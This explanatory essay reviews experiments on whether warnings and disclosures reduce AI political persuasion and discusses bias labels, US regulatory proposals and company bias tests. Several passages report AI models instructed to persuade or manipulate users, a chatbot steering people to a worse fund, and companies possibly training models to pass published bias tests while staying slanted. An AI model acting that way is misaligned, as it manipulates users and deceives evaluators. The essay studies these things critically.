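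Some participants who said they noticed the bias may also have been guessing. People who had no idea whether their model was biased might still have said yes about half the time, and only 54% did. If many of those who said yes were guessing, the two groups would have been similar, and the model would have influenced them about equally even if real awareness gives good protection.

### Warnings about autocomplete

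Assigning warnings at random avoids most of these problems. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, did this in the second of two experiments, which together had 2,582 participants. People wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an AI suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. Their opinions moved toward the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

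Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether they read the warning before or after writing. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters of users considered the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The warning resembled the notices in ordinary AI products that the AI can make mistakes. Users see these notices so often that they may no longer pay attention, and the notices don't identify which suggestions to distrust. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a routine warning fails, but weaker evidence about a more specific one, such as a notice that the suggestions favour abolishing the death penalty.

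Autocomplete seems to be so influential partly because people write the biased words themselves. The suggestions had more effect on people who wrote with them than on people who read them as ordinary text. But the views of the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted. These users weren't a random group, so their shift can't be compared directly with everyone else's. Still, it suggests that people can reject every suggestion and be influenced anyway, perhaps because the suggestions affect which arguments come to mind.

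### Warnings before a conversation

Warnings have worked better when people were about to talk to an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that messages about ChatGPT's politics weakened its corrections by 28%. They asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Of those asked, 93% held at least one. The 2,144 people in the final sample then discussed one of their mistaken beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

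Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. In the third, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The fourth read a similar message with details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The researchers could do this without lying because Altman has given money to both sides.

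The mistaken belief weakened by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The belief weakened significantly less after either partisan message than after the general caution. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of the blank-screen group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read about Altman.

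Between 76% and 80% of participants could say afterwards which bias the researchers had mentioned, if any. The message may therefore have reduced ChatGPT's influence by more than 28% among people who took it in. Even so, almost three-quarters of ChatGPT's influence remained after a message designed to make it look like a political opponent.

This is a smaller discount than some human sources have received. In the Yale experiment, distrusted sources such as *Pravda* moved opinion about 70% less than trusted ones, though part of that gap may have come from extra trust in Oppenheimer. The older studies of forewarning that Wood and Quinn cite found an average effect equivalent to about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the message about Altman. But DiGiuseppe and Robison point to recent experiments in which people found information about a policy just as persuasive when their own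 party's leaders took the opposite side, so the comparison with human sources depends a lot on which experiment one picks.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a larger reduction from a warning that didn't mention a party. Participants read that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers told the model to argue against each participant's starting view, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle.

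Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points toward the AI's side on a 100-point scale. Warnings reduced this by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true reduction may be larger, because people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody persuades them. The researchers' measure counted that drift as persuasion, and a warning can't prevent it. However, the true reduction may also be smaller, because people who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The first study partly guards against this because its outcome included choosing which of two charities should receive $100.

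### General and specific warnings

Orchinik and Rand's second study also tested whether it helps to know which way the AI will argue. One group read only the general warning. Another also read that the AI had instructions to persuade them to agree, or to disagree, with a particular statement. The general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86).

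This doesn't show that knowing the direction of the bias is useless. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the two warnings, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning. Naming the direction could have almost doubled that effect or removed most of it, and the study would probably not have detected either change.

Participants who read only the general warning would also have learned the direction of the bias from the AI's first reply, because it was arguing with them. Advance notice should help more when the bias is hard to see, as in an accurate summary that leaves out one side's best evidence.

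### Why some warnings work and others don't

Simply knowing that an AI is involved has little effect. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports that labelling policy messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, even though most readers believed the label.

Warnings that suggest a motive seem to work better than warnings about mistakes. The autocomplete notice and DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution said only that an AI might be wrong or unbalanced. People became more resistant when they read that the AI was biased against their party or might be trying to persuade them. A user who suspects a motive can guess which claims to question, whereas random mistakes could be anywhere. Warnings about mistakes can still help where there is a right answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling people what percentage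 of an AI's recommendations were wrong reduced how much they took on its bias.

Disclosing the motive behind a chatbot's advice doesn't always reduce the advice's influence. In Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

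Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they were promoting, but significantly less than the chatbot did. This is some of the most direct evidence that people may resist a biased human better than a biased AI. It doesn't show that people discounted the human's advice more, because the AI may have argued better, and the conversation transcripts offer tentative evidence that it did.

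People resisted an AI's influence best when they got help during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an AI tried to move people toward a negative belief, and an interface pointed out the AI's manipulative tactics to some of them. Those people shifted by 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.3 for people without the interface.

| What people learned | What they did with the AI | Change in the AI's influence | Experiment |
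|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Read a policy message | None detected | Described by Hedrih |
| The AI may be wrong or biased | Wrote with autocomplete | None detected | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
| A bank provides the AI and has an interest | Chose between two funds | None detected | Herweg |
| The AI leans toward the other party | Discussed an economic belief | 23% to 28% lower | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
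| Someone may have told the AI to persuade | Discussed a political issue | 46% lower (general warning only) | Orchinik and Rand |
| Which tactics the AI is using | Discussed one of eight topics | 78% lower | *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* |

The percentages come from different models, topics and measures, so they give only a rough ranking. But they suggest that a well-timed reminder works better than a notice at the start, which users may have forgotten by the third reply.

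The type of AI tool probably matters as well. In a conversation, the AI contradicts something the user has said, and a suspicious user can answer back. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who read about Altman did this, writing more and arguing more, with little sign that they had stopped listening. An autocomplete suggestion appears as the rest of the user's own sentence, so there is nobody to argue with. Researchers could separate the effects of the wording and the tool fairly easily by showing Orchinik and Rand's warning to people about to write with a biased autocomplete.

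The warnings that worked were all about an AI that researchers had set up to change people's minds. An everyday assistant usually has no such instruction, so a warning that it may be trying to manipulate the user would often be wrong. But it can still influence her. In *Just the Facts*, a model with no instruction to persuade gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, and their belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points. This effect was not detectably smaller than that of a model trying to persuade them. A user who looks only for an intent to persuade would miss this kind of influence, though in this case it was good for her.

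No experiment here shows whether a warning also halves the effect of an ordinary lean, and finding out would be very hard. If a warning halved the effect of 0.034 standard deviations that Kalla measured, a trial would need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that number. Users would also gain little from the warning, because the influence is so small.

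### Whether anyone corrected for the bias

A smaller change in opinion could come from correction, down-weighting or blanket distrust. The reductions in these experiments are about the size that sensible down-weighting would produce, but blanket distrust could produce them too. In the columnist example, the reader who ignored bias moved 0.80 of the way from her own expectation to his forecast. Cutting that movement by 28% would make sense if she were unsure of his bias by about 7 seats either way, and by 48% if she were unsure by about 11. Her uncertainty about the election itself was similar, at 10 seats.

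DiGiuseppe and Robison's results partly test whether users correct for an AI's bias. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left. ChatGPT then argues against rent control, which is surprising for a left-leaning source. If she corrected for its lean, she would find the argument more convincing than usual, as newspaper readers found surprising endorsements, but if she only trusted ChatGPT less, she would find it less convincing.

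The partisan messages still reduced persuasion after the researchers accounted for how well the mistaken belief fitted the participant's own party. This suggests that participants gave the source less weight or distrusted it, instead of correcting for its bias. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the researchers designed the check to answer a different question and had few participants on each topic. For some beliefs, such as that trade deficits are bad, it is also unclear which party's position the economists' view contradicts.

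Whatever people were doing, it left them further from the view that most economists hold.

Orchinik and Rand are more optimistic, because their warnings had no significant effect on general trust in AI, which fell by only 0.8 points out of 100. They take this as a sign that people became wary of political persuasion in particular. (DiGiuseppe and Robison did find a small but significant drop in general trust.) But someone can trust AI in general and still doubt everything that one assistant tells her. Orchinik and Rand always instructed their AI to persuade, so they couldn't check whether warned people would also discount a balanced answer. They call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical.

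It is also hard to say how much users should have discounted the AI's views. As with the Skeptic persona, if an AI has been instructed to argue for denser housing, its conclusion gives the user no information, but she would still be right to change her mind if its facts and arguments are good. The half of the effect that remained after the warning is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Without a warning, however, people are poor at judging when an AI deserves to persuade them, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. Developers can give that instruction without asking users to doubt the model's accurate claims.

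### An experiment that could detect correction

None of these experiments can properly separate the three kinds of discounting. Fisher and colleagues varied the model's bias but not what people knew about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison varied the warning, but their model always argued for the economists' view. Herweg came closest, by varying which fund the chatbot promoted as well as disclosing the bank's interest. But a choice between two funds can't show how much people corrected for the bias, and people can't tell from a disclosed interest how much to correct.

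A better experiment would vary the assistant's actual bias and disclosed bias independently. Participants could estimate numbers that the parties dispute but official statistics can settle, such as the percentage of refugees who find work within five years. Suppose the truth is 60 and participants expect 50. One group asks an assistant that overestimates and answers 70, another asks an accurate one that answers 60, and a third asks one that underestimates and answers 50. Some people in each group read that the assistant's answers on this subject run 10 points too high.

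The table shows what each kind of user would then estimate if she were as uncertain as the columnist's reader. The last column is for an unrelated subject on which, according to the disclosure, the assistant has no bias. There, too, the user expects 50 and the assistant answers 60.

| How the user treats the disclosure | Assistant says 70 | Assistant says 60 | Assistant says 50 | Unrelated subject |
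|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 66 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| Corrects by 10 points | 58 | 50 | 42 | 58 |
| Down-weights on this subject | 58.9 | 54.4 | 50 | 58 |
| Distrusts the assistant on everything | 58.9 | 54.4 | 50 | 54.4 |

As with the columnist's two forecasts, the answer of 50 distinguishes correction from the other kinds of discounting, but the answer of 70 doesn't. The unrelated subject then distinguishes people who give the assistant's answers less weight only where they have reason to from people who distrust it on everything.

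The experiment would also measure the harm from a wrong disclosure. If the assistant's estimates really are too high, correcting for the bias brings the user to 58, which is close to the truth. If the assistant is accurate, the same correction leaves her at 50, and she would have done better to ignore the disclosure.

To compare AI models with pundits, the researchers could show half the participants the same answers and disclosures under a columnist's name. Three actual biases, three disclosures (none, too high and too low) and two sources make 18 groups. If people's estimates typically vary by 25 points either way, about 150 people per group, or 2,700 in total, would usually be enough to detect the 8-point gap between 50 and 42. That is fewer people than Orchinik and Rand had. But people seldom discount human sources perfectly, so the experiment should be large enough to detect people correcting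 only halfway, which would take about 600 per group, or 11,000 in total.

Some participants would have to read a false disclosure, and the researchers would need to tell them so afterwards. The researchers could avoid some of this deception by drawing answers at random from a set that is 10 points too high on average, since a few of those answers would still be low. They should also ask participants the same questions a month later, because the Yale students' discount had disappeared after four weeks.

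Numbers are the easy case, so a second version of the experiment should test the selection of facts. The assistant could be given 20 true facts about a policing scheme and present six, most of them favourable. A user who corrects for selection would ask what else is known, or assume that the missing facts are less flattering than those she has seen. One who only trusts the assistant less would instead doubt the six true facts. The researchers could find out which response a disclosure encourages by counting follow-up questions and asking participants to guess how many districts saw crime rise.

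## Bias disclosures and ideological nutrition labels

Participants in that experiment would read how far an assistant's answers deviate from the truth and in which direction. Users of commercial assistants can't look this up, and supporters of disclosure want companies or outside testers to publish it. A bias disclosure is a statement by a model's maker or an outside tester about how the model leans or what instructions it has. An ideological nutrition label would show users a short, standard summary of a model's measured leanings, like the panel on a food packet.

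### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure think that if users knew as much about an assistant's bias as readers know about a columnist's, they could discount it in the same way. *AI Transparency*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, argues that developers' choices shape a model's politics at several stages, from the training data to the system prompt, and that the public sees very little of this. The institute thinks Americans should know where companies set "the ideological dial", but doesn't want the government to decide the setting.

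The institute therefore wants Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification". This would cover the values and behaviour the developer trained for, its policies on different kinds of content, known limitations, and later changes that affect the model's answers. Developers would also have to publish their tests of ideological neutrality and the results. The institute expects customers who dislike a model's lean to switch to another, and courts to use the documents in defamation and negligence cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar documents voluntarily, but the institute finds them too vague to show whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

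A published instruction can be very useful to someone trying to discount an AI's answer. The New Republic (2026), a left-leaning magazine, cites a list by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact of four times xAI adjusted Grok to fit Elon Musk's beliefs. In one case, xAI edited the system prompt to tell Grok not to name Musk as a top spreader of misinformation. A user who could read that instruction would know to distrust Grok's answer about who spreads misinformation, but would have no reason to trust it less about school vouchers.

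But even a perfectly fair system prompt can't rule out bias from the training data, so users still need someone to measure how biased the answers are.

### Rules about what companies intend

American policy so far deals mostly with instructions and intentions. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order issued in July 2025, limits federal agencies to truth-seeking and neutral models. To meet the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. The order also directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet this principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents.

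So an assistant can take a side under this order if the user knows about it. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall says this exception leaves room for his menu of declared perspectives. He also thinks it encourages companies to infer what users want and serve it to them, which is the quiet personalisation he opposes. The order's wording doesn't clearly settle whether that is allowed. A user who complains about taxes for months and then gets a libertarian answer has arguably prompted it, but she can't readily see that it is libertarian.

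The budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out in December what agencies must ask vendors for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

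Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. The information most useful for discounting a model's bias is therefore optional, and it goes to the agency buying the model. Someone at home asking ChatGPT about a tax proposal sees none of it unless the company publishes it. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

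In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would reach ordinary users. Under it, a company that distorts its system's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological aims could be illegally deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the reasoning that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for the truth and have "no basis to believe" otherwise. Some comments broadly agreed that this is the agency's business. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a national security think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people increasingly rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

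According to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company might avoid the charge of deception by making clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers asked for or would expect. The FTC wants this notice to be prominent, and more prominent the further the model departs from those expectations, but it has not proposed any wording or format.

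The FTC took comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July and didn't say whether or when it would issue a final version. The official record still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

Both the order and the FTC's proposal target developers who slant a model on purpose. A company that trains on ordinary internet text and ends up with a left-leaning model has no ideological objective to disclose, yet its users need to know about the lean just as much. Disclosure of an objective would also be a poor guide for users. A statement like "This model puts fairness between groups ahead of other aims" might suggest the direction of the bias on some topics, but not how large it is.

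### Labels for an answer's sources

Two other schemes would label the sources an assistant relies on instead of the assistant itself. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, proposed standard labels for AI-generated news. *UK Thinktank Calls for "Nutrition Labels" on AI-Generated News* (2026) reports that the labels would show whether an answer draws on peer-reviewed studies, professional news organisations or unverified user posts. The IPPR had asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Perplexity 100 news questions, and found that on average 34% of each tool's journalism citations went to a single news brand.

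These labels would help a user judge how reliable an answer's sources are, but not which way they lean politically. An answer that used only *The Guardian* would get the same "professional news" label as one that used only *The Daily Telegraph*, though the two papers usually support opposite parties. A count of how often each outlet appears would be more useful for discounting bias, and the IPPR's own research shows that testers can produce one.

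Novaknown reports that NewsGuard's ratings already appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini, but only for people who pay $4.95 a month for the NewsGuard browser extension. The ratings cover reliability, and a reliable site can still lean left or right. NewsGuard's election audit shows how an outside tester could also report which way a chatbot's sources lean. Left-leaning sites that posed as local newspapers appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' answers, and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. A user who knew this would expect hidden partisan sources to favour Democrats more often than Republicans, at least on questions like NewsGuard's.

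Even this figure may reflect supply more than any preference in the chatbots, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks were publishing far more at the time. The cause doesn't matter much for correcting an answer, but it affects how long the correction will stay useful. If conservative networks publish more next year, the same chatbots' sources could lean the other way.

### The tests companies publish

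OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, and each company chose the questions for its own test. OpenAI described its method in October 2025. It took about 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and wrote roughly five questions on each, ranging from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A GPT-5 model then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 for five faults:

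- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with charged language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did. Knowing this helps a user even if she doesn't know the size of the effect, because she can reword an angry question before she sends it.

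OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias, but that total includes recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased, consistent with the estimate.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that uses paired requests on 150 topics, and released it for others to run. The test also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing arguments (46% for Claude Opus 4.1) and how often it refuses to help (5%).

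These headline scores can't help a user correct for bias, because they don't show which side a model favors. A model that helped conservatives less in 5% of pairs and one that helped liberals less in 5% of pairs would both score about 95%. The companies already know which side each request came from, so they could easily fix this by publishing separate scores for left-wing and right-wing requests.

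The scores also depend heavily on who writes the questions. OpenAI described its models as close to objective on neutral questions, while *The Washington Post* found that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, argued only the left's side in 80% of its short answers. Both could be accurate, because the *Post* scored a 30-word answer as one-sided if it left out the other side's case, while OpenAI graded full-length answers for several faults. A user who had seen only one of these tests would have a very different idea of how much to discount than a user who had seen only the other.

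### A sample label

Published audits already contain enough information to draft a label for Grok 4.3, which both the *Post* and the Swedish researchers tested in 2026. Grok is a good test case for labels because its lean varies so much by topic. The Swedish scores run from −2 (wholly opposed) to 2 (wholly in favour).

| Line | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Overall lean, United States | Argued only the left's side in 40% of answers (plausible range 25% to 58%) |
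| Trans rights, United States | Argued only the right's side |
| Making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, Sweden | 1.22 (average of five other models: −0.03) |
| Banning burqas in public, Sweden | 1.36 (average of five other models: 0.54) |
| Uncertainty of the Swedish scores | Less than 0.4 either way from chance; grading errors not yet known |
| Reference point | American left and right; support for each Swedish proposal |
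| Version tested | Grok 4.3, through the developer interface, not the app |
| Date | June 2026 (United States); September 2026 election (Sweden) |
| Tester | *The Washington Post*; Bruinsma and colleagues |
| Personalisation | Grok adjusts to a user's apparent politics; amount unknown for this version |

The two uncertainty figures are rough calculations from the published totals. The range for the overall lean assumes one answer to each of the 30 survey questions the *Post* borrowed, and treats those questions as a random sample of American policy disputes. For the Swedish scores, 148,000 texts divided among six models and 107 proposals come to about 230 per score, so chance should move a score by less than 0.4 even if only a third of those texts counted toward it. These calculations cannot account for mistakes by the AI model that graded the texts.

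A sensible reader would start near the bottom of the label, which lists the model version, the test date and the tester. If her app runs a newer version than the one tested, the label is only weak evidence about the answers she gets. The date helps her spot this when a company updates a model without renaming it. She can use the tester's name to find out whether the tester has something to gain, as xAI would if it had tested Grok itself.

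The overall lean is mainly a reminder of what to look for. On a subject the label doesn't cover, such as school vouchers, she might guess that a one-sided answer is more likely to be missing the right's case and ask for it. But she can't discount an answer by 40%, because the figure is a count of one-sided answers and doesn't measure how far any of them would move a reader or how much each one left out.

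The label's topic lines should take priority over its overall line. On trans rights, she would ask Grok for the left's arguments, the opposite of what its overall lean suggests. She shouldn't be too confident about this, because it is based on how Grok handled a single topic in 30 words or fewer.

The Swedish lines are based on far more text. A Swede who asks Grok for a leaflet about the reporting duty should expect it to favour the duty, and should treat that as a fact about Grok rather than as evidence for the policy. But she can't use a score of 1.22 to correct a factual claim in the leaflet, such as how many migrants would stop going to the doctor. An American would find these lines harder to use because they are about Swedish proposals, though she might reasonably expect a similar lean on American immigration policy.

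She needs the reference point to interpret the other lines, because "left" and "right" here have their American meanings. She learns from the personalisation line that the answers she gets may differ from the tested ones, probably towards her own views, but not how much to correct for this.

So users can't make a numerical correction from any line on this label. They could if testers compared a model's estimates with official statistics and published the average error for each subject, along with how much the error varies from question to question. That variation is easy to confuse with the margin of error on the average.

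A label that gives only the average bias and its margin of error would lead careful readers to trust the assistant too much. Suppose an assistant overestimates refugee employment by 10 percentage points on average, but its error on a given question typically differs from that average by 10 points in either direction. After 400 questions, testers would know the average to within about 1 point. A user who took that 1 point as her uncertainty would treat the bias in each answer as almost exactly 10. If she expected 50% and the assistant answered 70%, she would estimate about 58%, using the same numbers as the columnist's reader. She should estimate 54.4%, because the bias in any one answer is much less certain than the average.

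### Whether readers use labels

Few people will do this arithmetic, so a label has to work for people who only glance at it. Researchers have tested several kinds of label on news, with mostly discouraging results.

Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, gave 985 Americans one slanted article each, on gun laws or abortion. The articles came from outlets such as Breitbart and HuffPost, but readers didn't see the outlet's name. Each reader got a random combination of three aids, or none. The first was a warning before the article to beware of biased coverage, with an example of one-sided language. The second highlighted biased words in the text and explained the problem when the reader moved the cursor over them. The third was a bar after the article showing the source's position on a left-right scale.

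The warning raised readers' ratings of the article's bias by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and the highlighting raised them by roughly 0.3. The left-right bar, the closest of the three to an ideological label, had no detectable effect on these ratings, but it did help readers tell which side the article was on. Readers need to know the direction of a bias to correct for it, so the bar may have been more useful than its effect on the ratings would indicate.

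The ratings combined how fair, partial, acceptable, trustworthy and persuasive readers found the article. A reader could therefore rate it as more biased just because the warning had made her distrust it in general. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether the warning would also make people distrust a fair article, since every article in the study was slanted.

None of the aids had a general effect on readers' opinions about guns or abortion. This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the articles had no significant effect on opinions either. If liberal and conservative articles leave readers with about the same views, a label has no influence to reduce. The three aids also didn't stop readers from seeing less bias in articles that matched their own politics.

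In a field experiment published in 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's reliability ratings next to links in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. They also ruled out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

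People who had read the most news from unreliable sites did seem to switch to better sources, though Aslett and colleagues called this evidence only suggestive. Most people rarely visit such sites, so a warning about them can do little to change what they read. By contrast, every user of a popular assistant would see a label describing its political lean. But they would see it on every answer and might soon stop noticing it, as they do with cookie banners.

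In the "AI-generated" label experiment that Hedrih describes, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some read that a human policy expert had written it, some that an expert AI model had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of participants believed the label they saw, the AI label had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the argument was, which may help explain why it didn't reduce persuasion.

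That label identified the author but not which way it leaned, so it gave participants no reason to discount the argument. It may even have added authority, since it described the AI as an expert trained in US policy. The study also deliberately used policies that few people feel strongly about. The warnings about ChatGPT's politics, which did reduce its influence, are better evidence of what a label disclosing an AI's lean might do, though they exaggerated the lean and appeared just before a conversation.

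These studies suggest that a label should appear beside the answer it applies to and point to something specific. A label such as "This model usually leaves out the case against this policy" would be closer to the highlighting that worked best for Spinde and colleagues than a left-right bar in a settings menu would. Nobody has yet tested such a label on an AI assistant to see whether it leads people to correct for the bias or only to distrust the assistant.

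### Who sets the zero point

Critics on the left and the right distrust the government to judge what counts as neutral. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws but warns in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) against "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC itself. The New Republic argues that "neutral" tends to move toward whoever complains loudest. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to four companies because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general suggested that such answers might be consumer fraud.

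This objection also has a technical version. In their joint comment, *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that developers have to rely on people's judgements to turn a newly trained model into a useful assistant, so there is no original, unaltered version that a tester could use as a zero point.

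These are good reasons not to let an agency certify a model as neutral, but a label needs only a visible reference point, or several, and none has to be certified as neutral. Some comparisons don't depend on where the researchers put the middle of the scale. On the Swedish reporting duty, for example, Grok was 1.25 points more favourable than the average of the other five models. A user who switches between Grok and Claude could use that gap without any opinion about where the centre lies.

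Differences between models can't show that all of them lean the same way, though. To show that, a label would need to compare the models with something outside them, such as the views of voters in the user's country or the approval of people on both sides. On factual questions, it should compare their answers with the facts instead, since some of what people count as left-wing bias may just be accurate information, as The New Republic suggests.

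### Tuning to the test, and labels that go stale

Once a score appears on a label, companies have a reason to improve the score rather than the model. They can train a model on a tester's published questions, and it could then give balanced answers to those while remaining one-sided on everything else. The digital rights groups cite reviews that found many AI benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. They think benchmarks aren't yet good enough for the law to require, and would use them for now to check claims companies already make in their advertising.

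Testers can partly protect against tuning to the test by keeping some questions secret and replacing them after each round. Suppose a model gives one-sided answers to 20 of 100 published questions and 40 of 100 secret ones of the same kind. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap that large, and the tester could publish both figures. However, critics can't check the secret questions for bias until the tester releases them. A company that removes a slant from all its model's answers to get a better score isn't cheating, since this is one of the changes supporters hope labels will bring about.

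Labels also go out of date when a company replaces a model or changes it without renaming it. Food labels have this problem less, because a manufacturer that changes a recipe knows it has to reprint the packet.

An equivalent rule for AI would make a label expire when the company changes the model or its system prompt. Under Vought's guidance, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product, which is a mild version of this rule. The main obstacle is that outside testers often don't know a model has changed. A short public notice of each update would solve most of that problem.

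### False reassurance

A good label could do harm by making users less careful. If a "low bias" label worked like the 97% accuracy figure that made an automated fact-checker seem less biased, users might stop looking for omissions on the topics where the model is worst. Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled items. Spinde and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Similarly, a label that listed migration and trans rights as problem areas might make an untested answer about taxes seem more accurate.

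One safeguard is never to print an overall verdict such as "unbiased", and to mark untested subjects as untested. A label could also list the model's most one-sided topics first. But a label that makes every assistant look dangerous could make users distrust all its answers, even though most are sound. The right balance probably depends on how often users encounter a serious slant, and the experiments with ordinary assistants suggest that the effects of slant are usually small.

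In research on conflicts of interest, some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing theirs. A company might likewise feel free to slant its model once it had published a label. This seems less likely for a general assistant, whose maker wants customers from both parties, than for one like Arya, which is marketed on its politics.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a mandatory label could also be unconstitutional. Courts treat many editorial choices as protected speech. They generally let the government force a business to disclose information about what it sells only if that information is "purely factual and uncontroversial." Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's notice fails this test because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. They compare this to making a newspaper print a permanent disclaimer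 about its politics.

However, the same groups support other kinds of disclosure and think some could be compulsory. A model card might qualify if it stuck to specified technical facts. So might the system prompt, since the company has already written it and wouldn't have to profess any belief by publishing it. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. (They also note that researchers disagree about how reliably such instructions control a model, so users may misjudge what a published prompt actually does.)

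This fits the America First Policy Institute's proposal better than the FTC's. The institute asks mostly for documents and test results, although a company's account of its "intended values" could raise the same problem as the FTC's notice.

The government could probably require the version, date and system prompt on the sample label, because they are plain facts. The lean is what a user most wants to know, but it may be harder to require because it depends on a contested reference point. The digital rights groups quote a legal analysis according to which laws are harder to defend when they require interpretive judgements, "such as assessments of possible bias".

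Outside testers avoid this difficulty because nobody forces them to publish. Newspapers and universities already measure how models lean, and they can choose their own reference points and defend them. The law could help by requiring companies to identify each model version, announce changes and let testers use the same app as the public. A conservative group and a progressive group could then each publish a label for the same model, and users would have good reason to believe whatever the two groups agreed on.
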